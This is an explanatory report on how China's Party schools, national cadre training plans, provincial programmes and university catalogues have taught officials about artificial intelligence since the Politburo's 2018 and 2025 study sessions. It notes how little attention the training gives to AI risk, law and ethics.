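# How China's Party Schools Have Trained Officials on Artificial Intelligence since the 2018 Politburo Study Session

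## The Politburo sessions on AI and the schools that train officials

The Chinese Communist Party runs its own schools to train officials throughout their careers. On 31 October 2018, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired a meeting on artificial intelligence for the Politburo, the Party's body of some two dozen top leaders, and told leading officials at every level to study the technology. The Politburo held a second meeting on AI in April 2025. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a short summary, or readout, after each meeting, and these two readouts remain the fullest public account of what took place.

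### Cadres and the schools they attend

The Party calls these officials cadres. The word covers officials of the Party, the state and state-owned bodies, including county Party secretaries, heads of state firms and presidents of state universities. Those who hold a leadership post are "leading cadres", the group Xi addressed in 2018.

Party committees run Party schools to train cadres. Wu (2024), in *An introduction of the Party School in China*, counts more than 3,200 of them in 2023 at the central, provincial, city and county levels. Some large state-owned enterprises also have their own schools.

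Officials attend different Party schools depending on their rank. The highest is the Central Party School in Beijing, also called the National Academy of Governance. According to the Party regulations that Wu tabulates, its students are provincial and ministerial leaders, heads of departments and bureaus, chiefs of state-owned enterprises, and the Party secretaries and presidents of centrally administered universities. The most junior people it admits are county Party secretaries and some younger county-level cadres whom the Party is grooming for leadership. Ordinary cadres, who are far more numerous, would study the subjects taught there, if at all, at lower-level schools.

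A thematic seminar lasts about five days, with eight hours of study a day, and covers a major policy of the central leadership or the local Party committee. A refresher course lasts at least a month. Courses for rising younger cadres are the longest, lasting at least four months at the Central Party School, three at a provincial school, two at a city school and one at a county school.

Political theory and Party matters come first in the curriculum, followed by economics, law, foreign policy and management. AI is one of the general subjects, which the Party calls knowledge training. The Party sets the terms for this training in its five-year plans for training officials. Central authorities write or approve most of the textbooks, but schools add their own material. The teaching also changes with the leadership's priorities. Wu recalls that under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s, the schools turned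 towards economic development and taught that markets could coexist with socialism.

In 2026 the Party chose Cai Qi to head the Central Party School. Mai's *Why the new party academy role* describes Cai as Xi's chief of staff, the fifth most senior official in the Party, and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo. For about thirty years the post has gone either to a future leader or to a senior figure in charge of ideology. Hu Jintao held it from 1993 to 2002 and Xi from 2007 to 2012, each as heir apparent. Zeng Qinghong served between them, and Liu Yunshan, then the Party's top ideology official, followed Xi until 2017. According to Mai, Xi sees the school system as a way to protect the Party's ideological purity and as a source of the expertise that senior officials need.

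### How a study session works

A Politburo study session, also called a collective study session, is a seminar for the Party's top leaders. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, according to the notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At each session, an outside expert lectures on one policy question, the members discuss the lecture, and Xi gives a speech.

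The Politburo usually invites an expert to speak at its study sessions, although the translator's note says it always does. 人民网's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a list of sessions since October 2022 on the website of the *People's Daily*, includes four at which senior leaders spoke instead. Topics have included World Trade Organization rules, religion, border defence and disaster relief. Lecturers come from universities, ministries' research institutes and the army, and once in this period from the Central Party School, whose vice-president Li Wentang lectured in June 2023 on adapting Marxism to China.

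Teaching is only part of the purpose of the Politburo's study sessions, which are too short for members to master a technology. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the 2025 session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly writes that Xi uses these meetings to make his preferences known to industry and the bureaucracy.

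Only those in the room hear the lecture at a Politburo study session. Everyone else relies on Xinhua's readout, which includes almost nothing about the lecture's content and consists mostly of Xi's remarks. Those remarks are a likely source of topics for a Party school that builds seminars around the leadership's major policies.

### The readout of October 2018

The 2018 session was the ninth of that Politburo's term and the first on AI. It came a little over a year after the government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets extending to 2030. The lecturer, Gao Wen, was a Peking University professor and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and he already sat on a new committee advising on the plan. The readout of the session doesn't describe what he said.

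Xi's speech, in DigiChina's translation, begins with competition between countries. He called AI a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it draws others along behind it, and said that developing it rapidly would help China take the initiative in global science and technology. He wanted Chinese scientists to be at the forefront of basic theory and the core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He named China's vast quantities of data and the size of its market as advantages. Xi also asked for more training of specialists, which is separate from the training of officials.

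The next long section covers economic aims. China was moving from fast growth to what the Party calls high-quality growth, and Xi presented AI as a source of productivity for that change. He wanted AI to spread through farming, manufacturing and services, give rise to leading AI companies and improve older infrastructure. The section also mentions consumer goods, supply chains and the sharing economy.

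The speech then covers daily life, including education, medicine, housing, transport, and care for elderly and disabled people, before turning to government. Xi called for AI systems suited to public services and official decision-making, for pooling the information that government departments hold, and for accurate prediction of what the public needs. Officials were to build smart cities and promote the "deep application" of AI in public security. The part on government is perhaps the most practical for cadres, since it concerns tools that a local government would buy and use.

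The next sentence, on risk, calls for analysis and prevention of the potential risks of AI, for protection of the people's interests and national security, and for AI that is "secure, reliable, and controllable". In English it takes up 35 of roughly 1,200 words, or about three per cent of the text. The sentence after it asks for research on legal, ethical and social issues and for laws and moral principles to keep the development of AI "healthy". Together, the two sentences make up about six per cent of the text, and neither names a particular risk. A cadre who used the readout as a syllabus would learn a lot about the uses of AI but very little about its risks.

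Xi's last sentence matters most for the schools. He said leading cadres at all levels must "assiduously study the leading edge of science and ..." and grasp the characteristics of AI and the laws by which it develops. In the same sentence, he told them to strengthen coordination, increase policy support and work together, so study was meant to make officials better at promoting the technology. He did not specify a school, a number of hours or a reading list.

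### "Safe" or "secure"

In Chinese, the sentence on risk uses the phrase 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). The second and third words mean "reliable" and "controllable", but the first means both "safe" and "secure". DigiChina chose "secure" in 2018. CSET chose "safety" for the same phrase in 2025, as did CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and the English side by side. In a note to the *Forum*, DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, writes that the right English word depends on the context and is rarely perfect.

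Translating *anquan* as "safe" or "secure" affects what an English reader thinks China's leaders are worried about. "Safe" suggests technical safety, meaning that a system does not fail, cause accidents or escape its operators' control. "Secure" suggests national security, and the 2018 sentence gives some support for that reading because it mentions national security a few words earlier (国家安全, with the same *anquan*). In 2025 the phrase follows a list of monitoring and emergency measures, and the paragraph does not mention national security, so "safe" fits better there.

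"Controllable" is also ambiguous, since the phrase does not specify who controls the AI. The 2025 readout also uses the word in another expression, 自主可控, about chips and basic software, which Webster takes to mean freedom from troublesome dependence on foreign countries. Controllable AI could also mean AI that does not produce content the Party objects to. This meaning is not stated in either readout, and the evidence for it comes from China's regulations, which Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI describe in the *Forum* as mainly concerned with political content, privacy and bias. The phrase is probably useful to the Party because it covers all these meanings, but a Party school lecturer who repeated it could be teaching any of them.

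### The readout of April 2025

The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April 2025, at the 20th study session of its new term. The official subject was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, whereas the 2018 session had covered the state of AI and its trends. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture.

Xi repeated most of his earlier aims, including breakthroughs in basic theory and the integration of AI with industry. He put more weight than before on self-reliance, naming high-end chips and basic software as technologies to master. A sentence acknowledging "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and key technologies appears in the CSIS text in both languages but not in CSET's English version. The 2018 text's calls for AI in public security and official decision-making do not appear. The closing paragraph, on international cooperation, includes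 an offer to help poorer countries and a call for global rules.

A full paragraph is now devoted to risk. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and that China should speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He said it should also build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. The paragraph ends by repeating the 2018 phrase that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable.

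The length has changed less than the layout suggests. The paragraph has about 75 words in CSET's English translation, almost exactly as many as the two sentences on risk, law and ethics had in 2018. But the whole readout is much shorter, at around 700 words, so the share has risen from about six per cent to about ten. Two different translators produced these texts, and the figures are rough. The main change in substance is the addition of the three systems, because somebody in government has to run them. The readout gives those officials little guidance, as it mentions no type of model, accident or misuse.

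Specialists disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and expected regulation to follow soon. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work). Toner saw the choice of lecturer as another sign of continuity, since Zheng works on computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas then booming. Wagner and Zhou took a middle view. They noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented" and that a full paragraph on safety is unusual in such a document. But an ethics guideline of 2021 and a revised national emergency plan of February 2025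 already referred to similar mechanisms. Wagner and Zhou thought the speech amplified existing policy without redirecting it, and doubted that it would speed up standard-setting.

All of them wrote within about a week of the meeting and had only Xinhua's text to interpret. Wagner and Zhou seem to have read it most accurately. Other contributors thought risk was not the main message. Triolo read the passage on chips as a response to American export controls, while Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw a decision to compete by adopting AI across the economy rather than by racing to general intelligence.

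The published text of Xi's 2025 remarks, unlike that of 2018, does not tell leading cadres to study AI. Xi called for AI education at every stage of schooling and for general AI literacy across society (全社会通识教育), which includes cadres but does not single them out. The paragraph on risk keeps part of the old instruction, saying that it is necessary to grasp the trends and laws of AI's development. The 2018 text explicitly gave that task to leading cadres, whereas the Chinese sentence in the 2025 text has no subject and both English versions supply "we". The omission does not necessarily mean that Xi had lost interest in training officials, since a readout is a summary and the Party may not need to repeat an order it has already built into its plans.

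### Other sessions on technology

The Politburo has also held sessions on related subjects: big data in 2017, blockchain in October 2019 and the digital economy in 2021. The blockchain session resembled the AI session of a year earlier. According to *CHINA-XI JINPING PRESIDES OVER POLITBURO STUDY SESSION*, a summary by the Indian institute CCAS, Xi asked for breakthroughs in the core technology, more influence over international rules, trained specialists, closer integration of blockchain with AI, and uses in fields from elder care to government services. A Politburo session on AI was therefore not unusual in itself, but AI is the only one of these four subjects to which the Politburo is known to have returned.

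None of the sessions that official media reported between May 2025 and July 2026 had AI as its subject. The closest in topic was the 30 January 2026 session on "future industries". CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* records Xi's call there to build on China's competitive advantages. The 30 July 2026 session was on the armed forces, and Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026) includes one line on the military use of unmanned, intelligent technology. No report of an AI session has surfaced from August to early December 2026.

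Official reports number the session of 28 April 2026 the 25th and that of 30 July the 27th. Epoch Times' *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026), from an outlet hostile to the Party, pointed out that Party media had published nothing about the 26th, so its subject is unknown. The *People's Daily* list also has no entry for the 13th session, in the spring of 2024.

AI does come up in the Politburo's ordinary business. At a meeting on the economy, also on 30 July 2026, the members called for wider use of AI under the "AI Plus" programme and for a better system of AI governance, according to *此行间·下半年经济工作部署提到人工智能，有何深意？* (2026), a report by Harbin's city broadcaster, 哈尔滨广播电视台.

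## Where AI stands in the Party's national training plans

Xi's 2018 instruction left the practical details open. The Party sets the subjects, hours and quotas for cadre education in its national training plans. The plans for 2018–2022 and 2023–2027 each name AI once as a subject, in a list of new technologies that cadres should know about.

### From the Central Committee to the classroom

The Politburo reviews each draft plan before the Central Committee, the larger Party body from which the Politburo comes, issues it. The Central Organization Department, which manages senior appointments, oversees the training. It calls senior officials to courses, inspects how lower bodies carry out the plan, and evaluates the results at the midpoint and again after five years. Since the department also has a large say in promotions, officials have a good reason to attend. The training regulations, which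 the Party revised in 2023, include sanctions for cadres who do not meet their training obligations, according to an unnamed senior official of the department in CSIS's translated interview *Providing Institutional Assurance for the High-Quality Development of Cadre Education and Training*.

The Central Committee leaves most of the detail to others. The earlier plan, 共产党员网's *中共中央印发《2018－2022 年全国干部教育培训规划》* (2018), requires every region, department and unit to write its own training plan or implementing measures. Local organization departments must send at least a fifth of leadership team members on courses each year. Party schools have some influence over what they must teach, because the 2019 Party school regulations give them a part in drafting their Party committee's training plans. The Central Party School also guides lower schools on textbooks and academic disciplines. A subject on the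 national list can therefore gain or lose detail several times before it is taught.

The Ministry of Transport's training plan, *2018—2022年交通运输干部教育培训规划*, repeats the national plan's item on new technologies, including AI, almost word for word and adds blockchain. The national plan gives cadres' scientific and humanistic literacy as the reason for studying these technologies, whereas the ministry wanted better professional skills and working ability. The ministry also listed the "application of intelligent technology" among its practical courses, beside subjects such as transport services and safety, but it set no hours for AI and outlined no course on it. Transport officials have obvious uses for AI, and a ministry with fewer uses may well have copied the national item unchanged.

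### AI in the 2018–2022 plan

The 2018–2022 plan has a chapter on Xi's political thought, followed by one that divides the rest of the curriculum into four parts: basic Party theory, Party-spirit education (training in loyalty, discipline and the Party's values), professional ability, and knowledge training. AI appears under knowledge training, where the Central Committee called for courses in "new knowledge and new skills" and gave the internet, big data, cloud computing and AI as examples. The stated purpose was to help cadres fill gaps in the basic knowledge their posts require.

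The paragraph of the plan that names AI also names more than twenty other subjects, including philosophy, diplomacy, religion, statistics, urban planning, workplace safety and mental health. The plan does not discuss the risks of AI or use the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable".

The plan set firmer requirements for training in professional ability than in basic knowledge. It normally required members of local leadership teams to take a professional course of about a week every year, on matters tied to the leadership's main policies, but AI is not among the policies it lists. For basic knowledge, the Central Committee encouraged cadres to use online courses and special lectures. An official could therefore follow the plan fully while studying AI only in an online lecture and not in a Party school classroom.

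The plan is much more specific about who should attend the Central Party School. Each year the Central Organization Department was to send at least 500 provincial and ministerial officials, about 800 county Party secretaries, about 300 bureau-level officials from central bodies and 150 newly appointed bureau heads. China has roughly 2,800 counties and county-level districts, so 800 places a year would be enough for every county secretary to attend within four years. If the school gave all these classes a lecture on AI, it would reach a large share of the people who run the country's local governments. But the plan sets no quota for training in AI, and it reserves the 500 senior places for "systematic theoretical study".

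### How many hours could go to AI

Under the 2018–2022 plan, leading cadres at county level and above had to complete at least three months or 550 class hours of training over five years. Officials below that level had to complete at least 12 days or 90 class hours a year. The 2023 training regulations apply the same minimums to civil servants of equivalent rank without leadership posts, according to the official in the CSIS translation.

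Most of the teaching in Party schools is political. The Central Committee required the central, provincial and city Party schools to give at least 70 per cent of their class hours to theory and Party-spirit education, with Xi's political thought as the main part. In the schools' main classes, Party-spirit education alone must take up at least 20 per cent. The rule is also in the 2019 Party school regulations and their 2025 revision.

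By a rough calculation, this could leave very little time for AI. If an official completed exactly 550 hours over five years and the 70 per cent rule applied to all of them, theory and Party-spirit education would take at least 385 hours. That would leave at most 165 hours for every other subject, or 33 a year, which is about four days at the 交通运输部 plan's rate of eight class hours a day. Those four days would have to cover the official's professional training as well as the long list of general subjects. Even if the official spent them all on general subjects, divided evenly, AI would get little more than an hour a year.

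This is only an illustration, because the 70 per cent rule applies to each school's timetable, not to each official's total hours. A short course on technology can contain much less politics if other courses at the same school contain more. Officials can also earn hours at other approved institutions, including universities, where the rule does not apply. The 550 hours are also a minimum. The transport ministry, for example, wanted its officials to do 50 hours of online study a year in addition to their time in class. An official interested in AI could probably spend far more time on it than the calculation suggests, but the plan did not require anyone to do so.

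The Party has meanwhile put more weight on political training. *新时代干部教育培训工作的重心转变* (2025), a study of the wording of the training regulations, concludes that the revisions of 2015 and 2023 moved the focus of cadre education from building ability to Party-spirit education. This did not necessarily reduce the time for AI, since the 70 per cent minimum has not changed. But it makes schools less likely to use their freedom to expand technical subjects at the expense of political ones.

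### Whether the 2018 session put AI into the plan

AI was probably in the 2018–2022 plan before Xi's speech on 31 October 2018. *Weekly Report 1|48 9.22.2018-9.28.2018*, a digest of Party news (Gitter, Bowie and Callan, 2018), records that the Politburo reviewed the plan on 21 September, 40 days before the AI session. The list of subjects was almost certainly in the draft by then. 共产党员网, the Party's website for its members, carried the full text on 2 November, two days after the speech.

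The drafters could still have added a few words about AI to the text in October, but nothing in the wording indicates that they did. AI comes last in a list of four technologies, with no special emphasis and none of the phrases from Xi's speech. That would be an odd way to record a new instruction from the general secretary.

The timing of the publication was also normal. The 2018 plan came out six weeks after the Politburo reviewed it. The Politburo reviewed the next plan on 31 August 2023, according to Xinhua's readout, and the text came out on 16 October, about six and a half weeks later, with no AI study session in between. The 2018 plan would probably have appeared in early November whatever the Politburo had studied that week.

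More likely, the session and the training plan both followed from an existing policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, had made AI a national priority in its development plan of July 2017, so the people drafting a list of new technologies a year later had good reason to include it. The call for cadres to learn about AI may already have appeared in the 2013–2017 training plan or the 2017 AI plan, in which case Xi's speech repeated an established policy. Even if the item was new in 2018, the September review would still place it before the speech.

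The session may have had more influence on the versions of the plan that ministries and provinces wrote after Xi had spoken. The transport ministry's version is weak evidence of this, because it does not mention the session and its AI item closely follows the national text. The ministry also added blockchain, probably before the Politburo's session on that subject in October 2019, which suggests that officials did not always wait for the Politburo. The ministry's text is undated, but it mentions the Central Committee's third plenum, in early 2018, and not the fourth, in late October 2019.

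### The 2023–2027 plan

In the current plan, published in 12371.cn's *中共中央印发《全国干部教育培训规划（2023－2027年）》* (2023), the Central Committee asks for training in information technology, AI, biotechnology, new energy and new materials. "Information technology" now covers the internet, big data and cloud computing, so AI is the only one of the four technologies named in 2018 that is still listed separately, which makes it slightly more prominent.

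The purpose has become vaguer, however. In 2018 cadres were to learn about new technologies to complete the knowledge their posts required, whereas the 2023 plan's aim is to "broaden horizons" (开阔干部视野). The Central Committee matched other subjects to particular posts but gave new technologies only this general aim, even though the item now belongs to a chapter on training for officials' duties. The plan came out almost a year after the release of ChatGPT and two months after China's rules on generative AI took effect, but its sentence on new technologies mentions neither generative AI nor any risk.

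Political training again comes first. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year plan on cadre education, training* (2023), a short English summary, begins with political judgment and does not mention AI or any other technology. The official in the CSIS interview ranks the content of cadre education similarly, calling theory "essential", Party-spirit education the "core", training for official duties the "key" and knowledge training the "foundation". Under the regulations, the first three are the focus of training, while knowledge gets only "attention".

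The new plan also divides the work more clearly among the institutions that train cadres. The 2018–2022 plan had called only for better management of the university training bases, the universities the Party has approved to teach cadres. The Central Committee has now asked these universities to use their academic strengths to teach "new knowledge and new skills", the phrase that introduces AI in the list of subjects. Party schools are to run courses on the leadership's major decisions, the needs of national strategy and the work of local Party committees. Online platforms, led by the national China Cadre Network Academy, are to provide the general knowledge officials need for their duties.

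A cadre who wants to know how AI works is therefore more likely to learn it from a university than from a Party school. This makes sense, since universities have computer scientists and most Party schools specialise in theory and policy. A search limited to Party schools would miss some of the AI training cadres receive.

The division is not strict. The 2023 list of topics for special courses includes self-reliance in science and technology and a modern industrial system, and a Party school could hardly teach either without discussing AI. The revised Party school regulations also leave room for AI. According to Xinhua's *CPC releases revised regulations for Party schools* (2025), training for official duties should follow the Central Committee's major decisions and national strategies and improve officials' ability to "guard against and defuse risks". That phrase covers risks of every kind,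 from debt to natural disasters, so a school could include AI among them, especially after Xi's remarks of April 2025, but the regulations do not require it.

The 2023 list will stand until 2027 unless the Party amends it, but schools can change their courses sooner. The 2018–2022 plan had already required them to update teaching materials as circumstances and tasks changed, so they would not need new instructions from the Central Committee to add a course on large language models or AI agents.

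### AI as a subject and as a teaching tool

AI also has a place in cadre education as a tool for running courses, as well as a subject taught in them. The 2023 training regulations call for more digital teaching and management and for the use of big data and AI, according to Sun Liping of the Liaoning Party School in *数字技术赋能干部教育培训* (2026). In its 2023 plan, the Central Committee asked schools to speed up work on "smart campuses" and "smart classrooms", and to use data on officials' training records and needs to draw up individual "learning maps".

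The system Sun describes would schedule classes, run examinations, and analyse each student's post, weaknesses and preferences to suggest suitable material. Officials would use virtual reality to practise handling difficult situations. Sun expects large gains in efficiency and satisfaction but offers no measurements to support this.

The article is more convincing on the obstacles. Some local authorities treat digital training as just putting lectures online. In some places, organization departments, Party schools and education authorities keep data systems that do not connect. Some regions have not written detailed rules to carry out the 2023 documents, so central policy sometimes stalls at the regional level before it reaches the classroom.

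An official could use all these systems without learning anything about how AI works or fails, so a report that a Party school has adopted AI is weak evidence that its students study the subject. Sun treats adopting AI and teaching about it as separate tasks, and wants schools to make digital literacy a core part of the curriculum, with courses on theory, technology, applications and ethics. Neither national plan goes that far or mentions the ethics of technology.

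## AI courses, lectures and reading for officials

Most of the documented AI training for cadres has taken place in provinces, cities and universities. Much less is public about AI training at the Central Party School, which trains the most senior officials.

### The Central Party School

No AI syllabus from the Central Party School has surfaced, but the evidence consists of only a few news reports, all from 2026. A full search of the school's website, its newspaper *Study Times*, its publishing house and the China Cadre Network Academy, which are more likely to list AI courses, could well find such a list.

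Xi opened a class at the school on 20 January 2026 for the heads of provinces and ministries. According to Xinhua, its subject was the Central Committee's fourth plenum, which set the direction of China's next five-year economic plan in October 2025. The class was not about AI, though AI may have come up because these plans cover technology.

The school's spring semester ended in July with 1,940 graduates, according to Xinhua's *CPC Party school holds spring semester graduation ceremony* (2026). Eight of them said in speeches that the school had improved their grasp of theory, their Party consciousness and their ability to advance China's modernisation. Eight days later, Cai Qi, the school's president, met the heads of Party schools from across the country. Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges Party schools to break new ground in their work* (2026) reports that he wanted training to focus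 on high-quality development, social governance and coordinating development with security. At the opening of the autumn semester on 29 August, he asked officials to study theory more deeply, strengthen their commitment to the Party and perform their duties better, according to Xinhua's *Officials urged to deepen theoretical grounding, enhance performance of duties* (2026).

Xinhua's reports on these three events do not mention AI, but they are only a few paragraphs long, and the school surely teaches many subjects they leave out. AI could also fall under the priorities Cai did name. Xi presented it in 2018 as a source of high-quality development, and a class on development and security could discuss AI's risks.

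The Central Organization Department and other Party bodies organise a training programme for bureau-level officials from central bodies. The Central Party School and Peking University are among the six institutions that teach it. Peking University's School of Continuing Education (北京大学继续教育学院) ran six of the programme's classes in 2025, including one on technology industries, the digital economy and digital transformation. According to its 2025 catalogue, none of the five classes it ran in 2024 was on digital technology. The new class is evidence of growing interest at a senior level, but it does not show that the Central Party School taught the subject, because the university lists only its own classes.

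### Zhejiang's ten lectures

The most detailed reports of AI training at a Party school come from Zhejiang, a rich coastal province south of Shanghai. From March to June 2025, the province held ten lectures on AI for officials across Zhejiang. According to 經濟通, a Hong Kong financial news agency, the provincial organization department planned the course with the provincial Party school and other bodies. The main classroom was at the provincial Party school in Hangzhou, with branches at the city Party schools, and officials could also watch a livestream on the province's online academy for leading cadres. Party schools often host courses that other bodies organise, and the revised Party school regulations make this one of the schools' basic tasks (中国青年报, 2025).

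Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business and head of the research institute Zhijiang Lab, gave the first lecture on the evening of 18 March. He started with DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose language model had attracted worldwide attention that January, and went on to discuss global trends in AI. According to Global Times' *E.China's Zhejiang launches AI training for officials across the province* (2025), he analysed technical advances, industrial uses and the world's AI ecosystems.

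The organisers announced that the series would cover general knowledge of AI, its uses in industry, government policy and examples from companies. Lecturers would also explain in detail how to use DeepSeek and other large models. According to 經濟通, the aim was to help officials understand national strategy and find openings for AI in Zhejiang's industries. The announced topics do not include risk, law or ethics, though a lecture on policy may have touched on them.

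The first lecture had 296,000 online attendees, about 150 times the number of people who graduated from the Central Party School in spring 2026. They also produced 432,000 online "interactions", according to *Global Times*, which cites the *Zhejiang Daily* and does not define the term. These figures show how widely a province can spread a lecture in one evening, but not how many people followed it to the end or came back for the other nine lectures.

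Even so, an official who watched the whole series would have spent far more time on AI than the national training plan requires.

The provincial course began more than five weeks before the Politburo's second session on AI, so DeepSeek's success is a more likely cause. Several places in Zhejiang had already held their own training before it began. On 3 March, Beilun district in Ningbo gathered more than 200 people from over 70 government offices, neighbourhoods and other bodies to hear Zhang Jinshan, an associate professor of software at Zhejiang University, explain what DeepSeek's models could do. Wenzhou followed on 5 March and Huzhou on 10 March, each with hundreds of participants.

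### Other local programmes

Some districts outside Zhejiang were teaching officials about AI a year earlier. On 29 February 2024, Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, gave a lecture called "AI Empowers Development" to officials in Shanghai's Huangpu district. The lecture opened a monthly series and a seminar on local governance, on the day the district Party school moved into new premises. According to 同济大学继续教育学院 (2024), Tongji's school of continuing education, Zheng explained that AI rests on computing power, algorithms, data and knowledge. He said that it was moving from perception to cognition and would change education, industry and civilisation. The Tongji summary does not mention any dangers.

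A month before that, Longhua district in Shenzhen had sent its second group of "chief data officers" to the University of Science and Technology of China for a course on AI. The university's School of Public Affairs (中国科学技术大学公共事务学院) reports that a vice-president of Longhua's Party school said at the opening that the first group had learned a great deal. The course fits the role that the 2023 training plan gives to universities.

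The most recent example is Ma'anshan, a steel city in Anhui province. 中国组织人事报 (2026), a newspaper for the Party's personnel officials, reported in late 2026 that the city had added AI to its own five-year training plan. The main classes at the city Party school now have an "AI+" module taught by people including officials, Party school lecturers, academics and the heads of AI companies. Since 2025, more than 2,800 officials have visited local sites such as a software park and a development called Turing Town.

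Ma'anshan also asked officials in its science, planning and commerce departments to propose uses for AI, and collected more than 300 suggestions. Those it has put into practice include an AI upgrade for a large open-pit mine and a smart camera system at an industrial park named after Xiaoshi, a computer vision company. The newspaper article opens with praise from the general manager of Xiaoshi's local firm, who found Ma'anshan's officials knowledgeable and easy to talk to.

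Company heads know things about AI that a Party school lecturer may not, and site visits let officials see systems in operation. But these companies want to sell to local governments or win their support, so an official who learns about AI mainly from them will probably hear more about what a system can do than how it might fail.

### What Peking University offers cadres

Peking University has been an approved university training base since 2009. Its School of Continuing Education publishes an annual catalogue from which Party bodies, governments and companies can order training. The titles below come from the AI and language-model courses in the catalogue's frontier technology section, excluding those on telecommunications and chips. A title can count in more than one row.

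| Course titles | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI and language-model courses | 26 | 31 |
| On industry, business, finance or the economy | 8 | 10 |
| On government or office work | 3 | 3 |
| Naming ChatGPT | 6 | 2 |
| Naming DeepSeek | 0 | 2 |
| Naming risk | 1 | 1 |
| Naming law or ethics | 0 | 0 |

About a third of the titles in each year concern the economy, such as "AI Empowers the Upgrading of Traditional Industries" and "ChatGPT and Trends in the Digital Economy". Other courses introduce the technology or cover its use in education, medicine and transport. The titles closest to an ordinary official's work, "AI and the Modernisation of State Governance" and "Applications of AI in Administrative Offices", appear in both catalogues. The university offered a course on general AI and medicine "from the perspective of ChatGPT" in 2025, and the same course from the perspective of DeepSeek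 in 2026.

Only one course has "risk" in its title, and it is about military uses of AI. In 2026, Peking University's School of Continuing Education (北京大学继续教育学院) added a course on the people-centred "good use" of language models, which may well discuss ethics. Lecturers can also bring up risks under a neutral title such as "Reflections on AI Technology and Its Prospects", so counting titles probably understates how much cadres hear about risk.

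The university does teach the risks of technology elsewhere in its 2026 catalogue, with a course on the ethical risks of brain–computer interfaces and several on data security, privacy and compliance. It also offers a course on AI, academic standards and digital ethics, but as part of a module on postgraduate education. The data courses and the ethics course are mostly in sections for company managers and universities, where few county officials would come across them.

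The catalogue also has a module on emergency management, which covers epidemics, disasters, workplace safety and angry crowds. None of the module's titles mentions AI, although local officials might have to help run the monitoring and emergency systems for AI that Xi called for in April 2025.

The catalogue offers these courses but does not record how often clients choose each one. Many managers of state firms study AI as a form of business education. In 2025, for example, according to the catalogue, the university trained 100 people from two departments of China Mobile in subjects that included AI, and taught 52 people from the state-owned liquor maker Moutai about brand management, including the use of AI in marketing.

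### How a readout becomes reading material

Many people in Party organisations encounter the Politburo's views on AI as assigned reading. After Xinhua publishes a readout, a university's propaganda office can put it on a monthly reading list and send the list to the Party committees and branches below it.

The Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), its theory study guide for May, lists twelve required items for staff and students. The third is the readout of the April session on AI. The others include Xi's remarks on visits to Shanghai and Yunnan, a speech to trade unionists and a report of Xi planting trees.

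The optional reading is three articles on AI. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, explains Xi's statements on AI in an article whose title refers to seizing a "historic opportunity". Rong Ke writes about AI and high-quality development. An Weifu's article is a philosophical essay on generative AI, and its title quotes the principle that human beings are ends. An's essay is probably the only one that offers a critical view of the technology, since the other two titles are about opportunity and development.

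Other institutions just reprinted the readout. Southwest Jiaotong University (2025) put it second in a booklet of four texts for staff political study, after the report of a Politburo meeting on the economy. Hebei's vocational college of rail transport (2025) issued it as a separate three-page study sheet. These reprints included Xi's full paragraph on risk, which names no particular risk but contains more on the subject than the topics announced in Zhejiang.

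The AI readout was routine assigned reading. 北京理工大学's *10月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2023) also required staff and students to read the readout of a Politburo session on reform of the World Trade Organization. Inclusion on such a list is therefore weak evidence of how important AI was compared with other subjects, or of how closely anyone read the text.

These lists come from universities and are for their staff and students, only some of whom are cadres. They are not Party school reading lists, and they cannot show what the official textbooks for cadres contain. There is some evidence that local officials do similar reading. Ma'anshan has made AI an important subject for its Party committees' theory study groups, and its Party branches study it at their regular meetings. The city also posts AI study materials on WeChat, where they have had about 24,700 views.

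### What officials learn

Officials in these programmes hear most about how AI can help the economy. They also get practical instruction, which became more common after DeepSeek gave local governments a capable Chinese model to demonstrate. Risk, law and ethics get much less attention than either.

This emphasis suits the work of most local officials, who must attract companies, improve services and meet economic targets, while national regulators write most of the rules on AI. But an official in Ma'anshan may have to decide whether to buy a camera system, what data to give it and when to distrust its results, even if they never have to judge whether a language model is dangerous. Lessons on privacy and on how AI systems fail would help with those decisions, but the published course descriptions rarely mention either topic.

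There is little evidence of what officials learned from this training. The reports on Zhejiang give attendance and participants' promises to keep studying. Hu, a teacher at the provincial Party school, told reporters that a better understanding of AI would help in designing courses, but that was at the start of the programme. None of the reports gives test scores or compares officials who took a course with those who did not.

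Ma'anshan came closest to testing what its officials had learned. Its organization department held a contest for this purpose, in which more than 80 officials from city departments gave presentations and demonstrated how they used AI at work. 中国组织人事报 does not report their scores. The contestants were also probably among the keenest users, so their performance would not show what the 2,800 officials who went on site visits had learned.

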